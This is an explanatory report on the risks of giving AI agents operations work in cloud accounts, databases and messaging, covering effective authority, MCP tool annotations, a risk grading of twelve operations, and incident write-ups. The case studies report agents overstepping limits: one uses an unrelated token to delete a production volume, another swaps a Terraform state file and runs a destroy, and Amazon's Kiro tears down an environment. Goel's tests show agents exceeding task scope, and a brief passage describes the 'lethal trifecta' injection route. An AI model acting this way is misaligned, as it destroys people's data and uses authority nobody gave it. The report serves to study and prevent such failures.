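# Delegating cloud, database and messaging operations to AI agents: the riskiest effects and how they are tested

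## Agents, tools, credentials and effects

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Engineers have begun to give agents operations work, including keeping servers running, changing databases, administering accounts at cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and telling colleagues and customers what has happened. An agent needs credentials to do this work. These are the passwords, keys and tokens that a computer system uses to identify a caller and decide what that caller may do. The credentials an agent uses to repair a database can also allow it to delete the database.

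Without tools, a language model only produces text. It can list the steps of a task, but the user has to open the calendar, run the pipeline and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool is a function that the model can call by name so that software carries out those steps. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) outlines an operations agent that uses tools to work with Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The agent receives tasks from people through chat or tickets, and alerts from monitoring software. It reads logs, queries the cluster, calls the cloud provider's programming interfaces, runs scripts it has written, and may pass part of the job to another agent.

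Messaging here includes message brokers, such as Apache Kafka or NATS, which store messages and pass them between programs, as well as email and chat, which carry messages to people. An agent may hold credentials for both.

### From a task to a changed system

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to free disk space on a build server that is running out. The agent has one tool, which runs commands on that server. A configuration file on the server contains a cloud token for a nightly backup job. The token also allows its user to delete volumes, the virtual disks that the team rents from its cloud provider. Most of the volumes hold old test data, but one holds the production database.

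The program around the model, usually called the host, sends the model the engineer's request and a description of the tool. The model responds with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments, in this case a command that lists the largest files. Nothing has changed yet. The host can show the call to the engineer and wait, compare it with a list of permitted commands, or run it immediately. The command runs under the server account's permissions, and the host sends the output back to the model, which proposes the next call. The loop continues until the model stops proposing calls or somebody interrupts it.

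When one of those calls goes to the cloud provider, the tool sends a request with the token attached. *Control Planes*, the documentation from the infrastructure software company Upbound, describes how its own product handles a request, and the order of steps is a useful model for the general case. The server authenticates the credential, checks that it has permission for the operation, checks that the request has the right form, stores the new definition, sends a reply, and notifies the controllers. Controllers are long-running programs that change the real system to match the stored definition. In a design like this, the agent can receive a reply reporting success before anything outside the database of definitions has changed.

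The provider checks whether the credential permits the operation. The request doesn't include the engineer's sentence about disk space, so the provider can't tell whether a deletion serves the task or wrecks it.

An effect is a change that an agent's action makes in a system outside the agent. If the agent removes old log files, their removal is an effect the engineer wanted. If it finds the token and deletes a large volume that looks unused, that is also an effect, but not one the engineer wanted. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) bases its threat model on cases like this, in which the infrastructure works as designed, the agent is benign but fallible, and the trouble comes from authority that exceeds the task.

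The log files and the volume are also accessed through different interfaces. Cloud engineers separate a control plane from a data plane, terms that AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. In the cloud, the control plane consists of the interfaces that create, configure and delete infrastructure and permissions. Launching a virtual machine is a control-plane action. The data plane consists of the interfaces that read and write the data inside running services, and AWS's example is getting or putting items in a database table. Deleting log files inside the running server is therefore a data-plane action, while deleting a volume is a control-plane action that removes every file on the volume in one request.

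How harmful an operation is depends on more than its plane, including whether anyone can undo it. AWS classes listing and describing resources as control-plane actions, although they change nothing. A data-plane command that empties a production table can do far more harm than a control-plane command that removes a test volume.

### Effective authority

If asked what its agent is allowed to do, the team in the example would probably say "run commands on the build server". This is the agent's authority, meaning the operations it has permission to perform and the resources on which it may perform them. The team would not mention the backup token, because nobody thinks of it as belonging to the agent.

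*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines terms for this difference. A permission is an operation paired with a resource, such as deleting volume 7. A grant is a policy decision that confers one or more permissions, and a credential represents granted permissions or enables somebody to use them. An agent's effective authority at a given moment is the set of all operations, each paired with a resource, that it can cause, whether by its own call or "through a credential or tool server in its reach". This includes permissions that nobody meant to give the agent and operations that another program performs at the agent's request. Operations that depend on a token leave the set when the token expires. The disk-space agent's effective authority includes running commands on one server and deleting every volume the token covers, including the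 production database.

Parkinson and colleagues examine a real product, in which a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of access token that covers all the user's repositories. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to that repository alone. A token limited to those permissions would suit this task but get in the way of the next, which might be repairing a failing build. Least privilege, the old security principle of granting only the permissions a task needs, is therefore hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, which has no single task. In common deployments, the agent's permissions are also fixed when the credential is issued, and the model cannot see them when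 choosing between actions.

The backup token gives the agent what Goel calls ambient authority, meaning the credentials, network access and system privileges that an agent inherits from the place where it runs. Goel writes an agent as a tuple *A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*), where *M* is the model, *T* the tools, *E* the execution environment and *P* the authority available to the agent. A reviewer who reads only the list of tools, which has a single entry for the disk-space agent, misses whatever *E* adds to *P*.

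Effective authority is easier to define than to compute. Parkinson and colleagues propose a central issuer that grants and tracks short-lived permissions, but they concede that it can measure only the authority it grants. It misses credentials inside tools, tokens that tool servers keep, and "confused deputies", which are programs with more power than their caller that end up using it on the caller's behalf. Parkinson and colleagues leave sound accounting as a research question.

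Agents may be more likely than people to use authority they don't need, though the evidence is thin. People mostly leave spare authority unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions. Goel gave a simple agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and tested it in four scenarios, running each ten times without defences and ten times with them. In one scenario the task needed only file reading and writing, but in four of the ten undefended runs the agent went beyond the task's scope by using a general command tool. In a scenario with secrets in the agent's environment, all ten undefended runs ended in unsafe behaviour. Ten runs of one model, in situations built to expose the problem, cannot give a rate for agents in general, but they are enough to make it a poor assumption that spare authority is harmless because an agent won't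 use it.

An available effect is one that the agent's tools and credentials let it cause, whether or not anyone has tested it. In the example, losing the production volume becomes an available effect as soon as the agent can reach the token. An exercised effect is an available effect that an evaluation made the agent cause, or gave it a real chance to cause, and then checked for in the system's state.

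The disk-space task shows why both parts of that definition matter. If a tester runs it in a copy of the environment and reads only the agent's closing message, in which it reports freeing 40 gigabytes, the test has exercised no effects, because the message is only the agent's own account. If the tester compares the files before and after, the test has exercised file deletion. It has exercised volume deletion only if the tester left a working token in place, with expendable volumes it could be used to delete, and checked those volumes afterwards. Finding the volumes intact is still a result, because the agent could have deleted them.

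### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, every new data source required its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Now the owner of a system, or anyone else, can write a small program called an MCP server that offers tools in a standard form. The agent's host runs a client that requests the server's list of tools, passes their names and descriptions to the model, and sends the model's calls back to the server. The server carries out the calls, often with its own credential. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to implement access controls and lets them vary the list of tools according to the caller's authorisation, so a caller with only read permission may see only tools that read. The specification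 only recommends that a human be able to refuse a call (its word is "should"), so an agent that never asks anyone for approval can still comply with the protocol.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made it easier for a server to pause partway through a call and ask the user for confirmation. In an endorsement published with the release, the database company Supabase said it wanted this for queries that would delete data (Model Context Protocol project, 2026). The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year.

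### What 177,000 tools let agents do

Many MCP servers are public, so it is possible to see what kinds of effect developers are making available. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers published on GitHub and on Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein had a language model sort each tool by its direct impact. Fourteen people with graduate training in machine learning sorted samples by hand and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

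| Kind of tool | What it lets an agent do | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Read and search data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Plan, calculate, analyse | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Change something outside the agent | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools are a minority of the tools developers publish, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

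The action category includes editing files, running code, logging in, operating other companies' software, calling and messaging people, and steering robots. Editing a draft and deleting a storage volume both count as actions, and Stein suggests that later work should separate actions by reversibility and consequence. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer, not from cloud or database administration. This may make effective authority harder to determine, because such tools have no fixed list of effects and can do whatever the logged-in account or any credential they can reach allows. Stein acknowledges that the method cannot track what agents do with them.

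Downloads are a weak measure of use because they count installations, and a tool installed once may run a million times or never. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, to download figures. The count also treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server offers one tool that reads and nine that write, a developer who installs it only to read still adds nine action "uses" to the total. The figures omit private tools, cached copies, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors inside chat products. A company's internal operations agent could easily depend entirely on these. Stein cautions that the numbers may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what runs in routine production.

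Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a sample of 998,481 actual tool calls made by Claude models through the company's public programming interface. Nearly half were for software engineering. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, which would be roughly 8,000 in the sample. This low share is compatible with Stein's 65%, because most changes that agents make are presumably small and easy to reverse. But Anthropic sees only its own customers' calls, it sees each one in isolation, and Claude classified them. Some of the calls may have been simulations. Whether a deleted volume can be restored also depends on the team's backups, which a tool call seldom reveals.

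## What makes one operation riskier to delegate than another

The agent in the disk-space example could free space by removing old log files or by deleting a volume. Most engineers would let it remove the logs without asking but would want a chance to refuse before it deleted the volume. Six properties explain most of the difference. The more of them an operation has, the more authority a team gives an agent by delegating it.

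### Six properties

An operation is riskier to delegate if nobody can undo it. A destructive effect is a change that the agent or operator can't reverse with the means at hand, so the same command can be destructive for one team and an annoyance for another. A team that restored its database from a backup last month can expect to recover from the loss of a table, but a team that has never tried needs a recovery drill, which is an attempt to restore the damaged state, to find out whether it could.

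An operation is also riskier when it affects more data or resources. Deleting a Kubernetes namespace, a named section of a cluster, deletes every object inside it. A database update with no condition changes every row in the table. Both take one short command, so a person who approves commands one at a time gets little warning of how much each one will change.

Some operations grant new access by adding a role, key or token. If an agent uses a short-lived token to create a permanent key, the agent or anyone else who finds the key can keep using it after the token expires. Short-lived credentials therefore protect a team much less when they let their holder create long-lived ones.

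Other operations remove the means of recovery or the record of what happened. Deleting a backup causes no outage, and customers don't notice it, but if the original data is later deleted, the loss may be permanent. If the agent deletes logs, the team can't tell what else it did.

An operation is also riskier to delegate if it can make other systems or people act. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give the example of a company that sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier did. Because the system can't undo an outsider's reaction, Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only way to control such effects is in advance, by deciding whether and when outsiders see them. The same applies when a program acts on a message it reads from a queue, or when a colleague reads in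 chat that the database has failed and starts moving traffic to the standby.

Finally, the damage may appear late. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) includes an incident in which an agent chose an oversized cloud database and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. During such a delay, nobody stops the agent from repeating the mistake, and other work comes to depend on the bad state. Many teams also delete old backups on a schedule, so the last good copy may be gone before anyone looks for it.

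### Pure, read, write and destructive tools

Six properties are too many to check before every call, so software usually relies on a simpler label on each tool. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses four classes, an idea borrowed from compilers that classify code by what it may read or write. A pure tool computes a result from its arguments alone, such as the date of "next Friday". A read tool reads state without changing it. A write tool changes state in a way that somebody can correct later, such as moving a meeting. A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches people or moves money. Write and destructive tools are both called mutating tools because they change state.

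Each class implies a rule for the agent. It does not need to call a pure tool for a value it already has, and it should not repeat a read unless a write has happened since. Before a write, it should read the state it is about to change. Before a destructive call, it should propose the action and wait for the user to confirm.

Kovalenko and Redchych classify an operation as write or destructive by its consequences rather than its mechanism. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but they class it as destructive because the recipients have read it.

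They record idempotence separately. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as doing it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent, while sending an email isn't. The difference matters most when a reply is lost. If an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Retrying may pay the invoice twice, and not retrying may leave it unpaid.

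Agents often retry writes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Li (2026) in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Adding an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request, cut repeats from 28% to 4%. The 28% starting figure is below the 56–74% range, presumably because it comes from a different set of episodes.

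Operations also can't be ranked on a single scale from safe to dangerous, because an idempotent operation can be safe to repeat but unsafe to reorder. Trofimov and Novikov compare adding to a number with deleting. Two additions to a stock count give the same total in either order, but repeating one by mistake makes the count wrong. Repeating a deletion does no further harm, but its order relative to other operations matters, because copying a table before deleting it preserves the data, while deleting it first leaves nothing to copy. An agent that retries freely is therefore more dangerous with additions, and two agents working at the same time are more dangerous with deletions.

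Attaching a label to a tool doesn't ensure that a model will act on it. Kovalenko and Redchych tested small open models in a simulated office and a simulated shop. Before training, one model with about four billion parameters deleted or sent something 94 times without the confirmation its instructions required. Training made models much better at the tasks they had practised, but models that never saw the labels learned to ask for confirmation before using tools with particular names, and did so much less often with new tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Larger models may well do better, and none of these tools administered a cloud account, but the result is a reason for the host, as well as the model, to check the label.

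### MCP annotations are hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach labels, called annotations, to each tool. Four annotations in the July 2026 version describe behaviour. The definitions and defaults below follow MCP's *v2026_07_28*, a reference for its Python SDK.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | What a client should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
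| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; when false, it only adds | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

A client that follows these defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may make destructive changes, do further damage if called again, and reach the outside world.

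The annotations are optional, and the protocol does not enforce them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, as the maintainers explained in a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For a guarantee, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the tool can reach.

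A client may still use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. If a trusted server marks a tool read-only, the client might run it without asking, so an honest developer who labels a tool carelessly can remove the only step where a person would have seen the call.

Even an accurate label can mislead, because `destructiveHint` separates destructive updates from additive ones, and additive operations can also be risky. Creating an administrator's access key is additive, and so is emailing every customer, which Kovalenko and Redchych would class as destructive. A developer who followed the maintainers' advice to set `destructiveHint` to false on additive operations could mark both tools as non-destructive in good faith. A tool that prints a stored password could likewise be labelled read-only, because Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* describes read-only tools as ones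 that don't create, update or delete data in any system.

Estimates of how many tools carry annotations differ. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in MCP's official registry and found that annotations were widely used but too coarse to describe what a call does. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools, from 195 servers, had none. Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap. In the smaller sample, every server with tools had annotated either all of them or none, so coverage seems to depend on whether a server's developer used annotations at all.

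A tool's label also can't describe what the tool makes possible in combination with others. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of an email search tool, which can't be judged safe or dangerous without knowing what else the agent can do. They cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions in a calendar entry and forward private data, even if every tool is labeled correctly.

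### One argument can change the operation

A label that applies to a whole tool can't distinguish its harmless uses from its destructive ones. For example, the Model Context Protocol documentation defines a tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a free-text SQL query. The same tool, with the same label, can count the rows in a table or delete the table. If the developer marks it destructive, the user may have to confirm every harmless count, and will probably stop reading the prompts. A read-only label would be false unless the credential behind the tool allowed only reads, because the agent could still send a deletion.

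Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, call an argument authority-bearing when its value can do any of the following:

- redefine the target of the action, as GitLab's `target_project_id` does by selecting a project
- send data to a destination, such as the web address in Firecrawl's `webhookUrl`
- change the principal or tenant, meaning the identity or customer account on whose behalf the tool acts
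- change the mode of execution, as `shell` does in a tool called Desktop Commander, where it selects the program that interprets a command

They treat arguments such as filters and page numbers as carrying no authority. In operations work, a flag that turns a trial run into a real one would count as a change in the mode of execution, even though the tool's name stays the same.

An argument's name is not a reliable guide to whether it carries authority. Ameur and colleagues tested a labeller that matches patterns in names on a set of real changes to tools. It flagged 84, of which their manual review confirmed 66, and missed at least 10 others. In a staged test, it also missed an argument called `env`, which selects the environment a deployment goes to. Changing that value from test to production may be an agent's most consequential action. Their safer default is to assume that every argument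 carries authority until somebody marks it as harmless, though this causes more interruptions. Developers can also add arguments that carry authority to a tool after a user has approved it.

An omitted argument can also add risk. The tool may apply a default that it declares, or the server may choose a value the client can't see. An agent that omits a cluster's name could therefore change whichever cluster the server is configured for, and a reviewer who checks only the arguments in the call would find nothing wrong.

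The definition fits messaging less well. Ameur and colleagues classify free content as an argument without authority, which is reasonable for the text of a note. But when an agent writes to the engineer on duty, what the engineer does next depends on the text. "The backup finished" and "delete the old cluster now" can go to the same recipient through the same tool, and only the content distinguishes the routine notice from the instruction that could take down a service.

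The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have not settled whether a tool's annotations should vary from one call to the next. According to the MCP documentation, an interest group on tool annotations is considering runtime annotations, which could in principle let a server label a particular query instead of the tool that runs it. Until something like that exists, a team that needs to treat calls to the same tool differently has to inspect the arguments itself or split the broad tool into narrow ones with separate credentials.

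### Twelve operations graded

The table below grades twelve operations on the six properties. A 2 means the property clearly applies, a 1 means it applies in part or depends on the set-up, and a 0 means it usually doesn't apply. The grades and each operation's place in the four-way scheme are this report's own judgments, based on how such systems usually behave.

The grades apply to a team that backs up its production database every night, keeps its Kubernetes definitions in version control, and has no other copies of its data. Each row covers only what the call itself does, not what somebody might do next.

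| Operation | Class | Hard to undo | Many resources | New authority | Recovery or records lost | Others act | Late damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud: delete a volume of customers' files | Destructive, idempotent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud: create an administrator's access key | Write, not idempotent | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cloud: turn off the account's audit log | Write, idempotent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
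| Kubernetes: change how many copies of a program run | Write, idempotent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kubernetes: delete a namespace | Destructive, idempotent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kubernetes: read a stored password | Read, idempotent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Database: overwrite one column in every row | Destructive, idempotent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Database: drop (delete) a table | Destructive, idempotent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
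| Database: delete the nightly backups | Destructive, idempotent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Messaging: shorten the time a broker keeps messages | Destructive, idempotent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Messaging: resend a day of order messages | Write, not idempotent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Messaging: email every customer | Destructive, not idempotent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Some of the grades need explaining. The team can delete an access key in seconds, but that doesn't reverse what somebody has already done with it. Switching the audit log back on doesn't create records for the hours it was off. Reading the stored password doesn't strictly enlarge the agent's effective authority, because the password was already within its reach, but it copies the password into the agent's conversation and perhaps its logs, where other people and programs may find it. Shortening the time a broker keeps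 messages makes it delete the older ones, and restoring the setting doesn't bring them back.

Operations in the write class vary widely in risk. The class includes changing the number of running copies, which is about as safe as a mutating operation can be, but also turning off the audit log and creating an administrator's key. A policy that requires confirmation only before destructive calls would allow all three to run unconfirmed.

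Row totals are a bad way to rank these operations. The administrator's key totals 5 and the resent orders total 6, although whoever holds the key can probably carry out every cloud operation in the table. For most teams, a single 2 under new authority, or under recovery and records, should be enough to require approval, whatever the other scores.

Reasonable people would order the list differently. A database administrator might put dropping a table near the top, because restoring last night's backup would still lose today's orders. The 1 in that row also depends on a backup that the team may never have restored. A security engineer would probably start with the access key, though the key hardly matters in an account that holds only test data. A bank that must account for every change to its systems would rank the audit log higher than a three-person company would. Some people would not put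 an embarrassing email to customers in the same category as lost data, since a quick correction repairs most of the harm.

The grades describe how bad a mistaken call would be, but not how likely it is. To decide where to spend its effort, a team also needs to know which mistakes agents make.

### What users report most often

The broadest count of safety failures so far covers coding assistants, which share many tools with operations agents. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues, public reports that users file on GitHub, from the repositories of 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues looked relevant, cutting the set to 789. Human reviewers confirmed that 547 of these described safety failures during ordinary work, and rated 326 of the 547 high or critical in severity.

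| Kind of failure | Reported issues | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassing an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Corrupting data without deleting it | 10 | 1.8% |

One issue can have several labels, so the rows overlap. An agent that deleted a folder after its user had told it to leave the folder alone would count in at least two rows. Al Hasan and Biswas define a destructive operation as an irreversible command that permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation. Their example is an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code, losing 23 days of work. None of the 185 research papers they reviewed on the safety of AI-generated code, published between 2020 and 2025, covered this kind of failure.

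The study counts reports, and nobody knows how many sessions produced them, so its totals don't establish that agents delete data thirteen times as often as they corrupt it. People who file public issues are not a random sample of users, and a company that loses a production database may keep quiet about it. The language models discarded about 95% of the issues before human review, so the totals omit any failures the models missed. The systems also do different work from an operations agent. Deleted source code and local files probably make up much of the 134, and coding assistants seldom have the chance to email every customer or change how long a broker keeps its messages.

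Reports probably also undercount corruption because it can take longer to notice. A user whose folder has vanished notices quickly and knows which program to blame, but if an agent writes wrong values into one column, the user may not find out for weeks. By then, other programs and people have changed the same rows, and the user may never connect the error with the agent. The reports are therefore a good reason to guard against deletion, but ten reports of corruption are weak evidence that corruption is rare.

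## Cloud accounts and infrastructure code

Operations engineers often have broad permissions on a cloud account's control plane because they can't predict which part will break. An agent that takes over their work may inherit those permissions, and most of the danger comes from a few of the operations they allow.

Deleting a database can also delete its backups. Amazon's managed database service deletes automated backups along with the database unless the caller asks to keep them, but it keeps manual snapshots.

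Deleting an encryption key can do more damage than deleting the files it protects, though the damage is less visible. The files stay where they are, but nobody can read them or any backup that depends on that key. AWS makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a key.

An identity policy lists what a person, program or role may do in a cloud account. An agent that can edit policies without restriction can give itself any other permission, so it effectively controls almost the whole account, even if its own policy lists few permissions. It can also lock out the people who would repair any damage it causes.

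Network rules determine which addresses can reach a machine. An agent trying to fix a failed connection might open a database to the entire internet. This may well fix the connection, but strangers could copy the data, and restricting access later wouldn't remove their copies.

Audit logs cost money to store, so an agent told to cut the bill might switch off the logs that record its own actions. An agent can also raise the bill by starting large machines or leaving duplicates running.

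### How a state file decides what to delete

Many teams describe the cloud resources they want in text files, known as infrastructure code, and a program such as Terraform sends the requests to create them. Terraform also keeps a state file, which records the real resources it manages.

`terraform plan` lists the differences between the resources in the configuration and those in the state file. `terraform apply` acts on these differences by creating resources that are only in the configuration, deleting those that are only in the state file, and updating those in both whose settings differ. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource in the state file.

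Terraform checks whether the resources listed in its state file still exist, but it doesn't search the account for others. If the state file is missing, `terraform apply` tries to create a second copy of everything in the configuration. If somebody swaps in a different state file, `terraform destroy` removes the resources listed in that file. A person who approves `terraform destroy` without reading the plan can't tell whether it will remove two test servers or all of the company's infrastructure.

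### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Both of these things happened to Alexey Grigorev in one evening. He runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On 26 February he was moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The account below is based on his *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026).

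1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform set-up that already managed the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Claude ran a plan and then an apply. Grigorev saw a long list of resources that should already have existed and cancelled the apply, but Terraform had created some of them.
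3. He told Claude to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
4. While Claude worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude announced that it would use `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.
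6. The state file now listed production. The command removed the database, the private network, the cluster, the load balancers and the machine that gave engineers access to the network.

The command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't pause for confirmation. Grigorev found out when he opened the course platform and it was down.

Fortune (2026) names a small set-up mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the missing state file alone could not have caused the deletion of production, because without it Terraform had no record of production. Terraform could delete production only because the file was restored in the middle of a clean-up. The file was old, and people describe it as stale, but its list of production resources was still accurate enough for Terraform to find and remove them.

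The automated snapshots were gone too. The AWS console still listed a backup from 2 a.m., but Grigorev couldn't open it. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Until the restore, he had been planning how to rescue the current course and had to consider that the older courses might be permanently lost.

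### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The AI Incident Database dates the company's loss of production data to 24 April. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day.

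The agent was doing a routine task in staging, PocketOS's test copy of its system. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface (API), including deleting volumes.

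One request with that token deleted the production volume in nine seconds, by Crane's count. Railway's API didn't require confirmation. The volume's backups disappeared from PocketOS's view at the same moment, and the newest copy it could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

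Crane posted about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway on 29 April, reports that the company recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. Accounts that end with Crane's post therefore wrongly describe a permanent loss. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up any of its own. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, attribute the recovery to the provider's own backups.

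The two accounts differ on what happened to the ordinary backups. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that they were deleted too. Abdelwahab writes only that the deletion made them look unavailable. In either case PocketOS couldn't reach them, so the effect was destructive for PocketOS even though Railway was later able to reverse it.

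When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the principles it had violated. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. A model questioned after a disaster can use the conversation to write a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes what produced the call. The request and the deleted volume are better evidence.

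### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

The third case is less well documented, because the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* relies on four unnamed people for the main event. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Employees told the paper that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't obtained a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

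Amazon publicly replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon also told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

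The paper reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon told the paper that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later public reply, Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. The two statements are consistent if the event was internal, but outsiders can't check whether it was.

In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter often critical of Amazon, describes the operation as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-code service. Amazon's reply doesn't include this detail, but if it is right, the incident resembles the one at DataTalks.Club.

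In March, Amazon issued a second correction, about separate outages in its retail business. In one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

### The dispute over blame

Each of these accounts comes from someone with a stake in the matter. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted, Railway wants customers to bring their agents to its platform, and Amazon sells Kiro. It helps to ask, for each suspected cause, whether the loss would still have happened without it.

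PocketOS would not have lost its database that Friday if the model had acted differently. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Crane adds that it broke explicit safety rules, but the rule the agent quoted in its explanation covers destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of source code, and doesn't mention cloud volumes. The breach is therefore less clear-cut than he suggests. Still, an agent shouldn't delete a volume while doing a different task, even if no rule forbids it.

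The case against the model is weaker at DataTalks.Club, because Claude had argued for a separate set-up and announced the destroy command before running it. Still, it had replaced the state file that determined what the command would destroy, and it apparently didn't check what the file listed before running the command.

Grigorev blames himself for delegating Terraform commands and for relying on backups he had never fully tested. Others agreed. In the Hacker News thread posted by dsr12 (2026), *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, one commenter argued that it made no difference whether a person or a bot ran Terraform, because the point of a two-step process is to read the plan before applying it. The sequence of events supports this, since a plan for the destroy would have listed the production database by name. Expertise alone wasn't enough to prevent the deletion,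 since Grigorev teaches Terraform in his courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, one user objected that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file. Without the token, the agent couldn't have made the call. Crane says he had no idea what the token could do. Abdelwahab partly concedes this, saying that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one didn't make clear which to pick, and the easiest route gave the most access.

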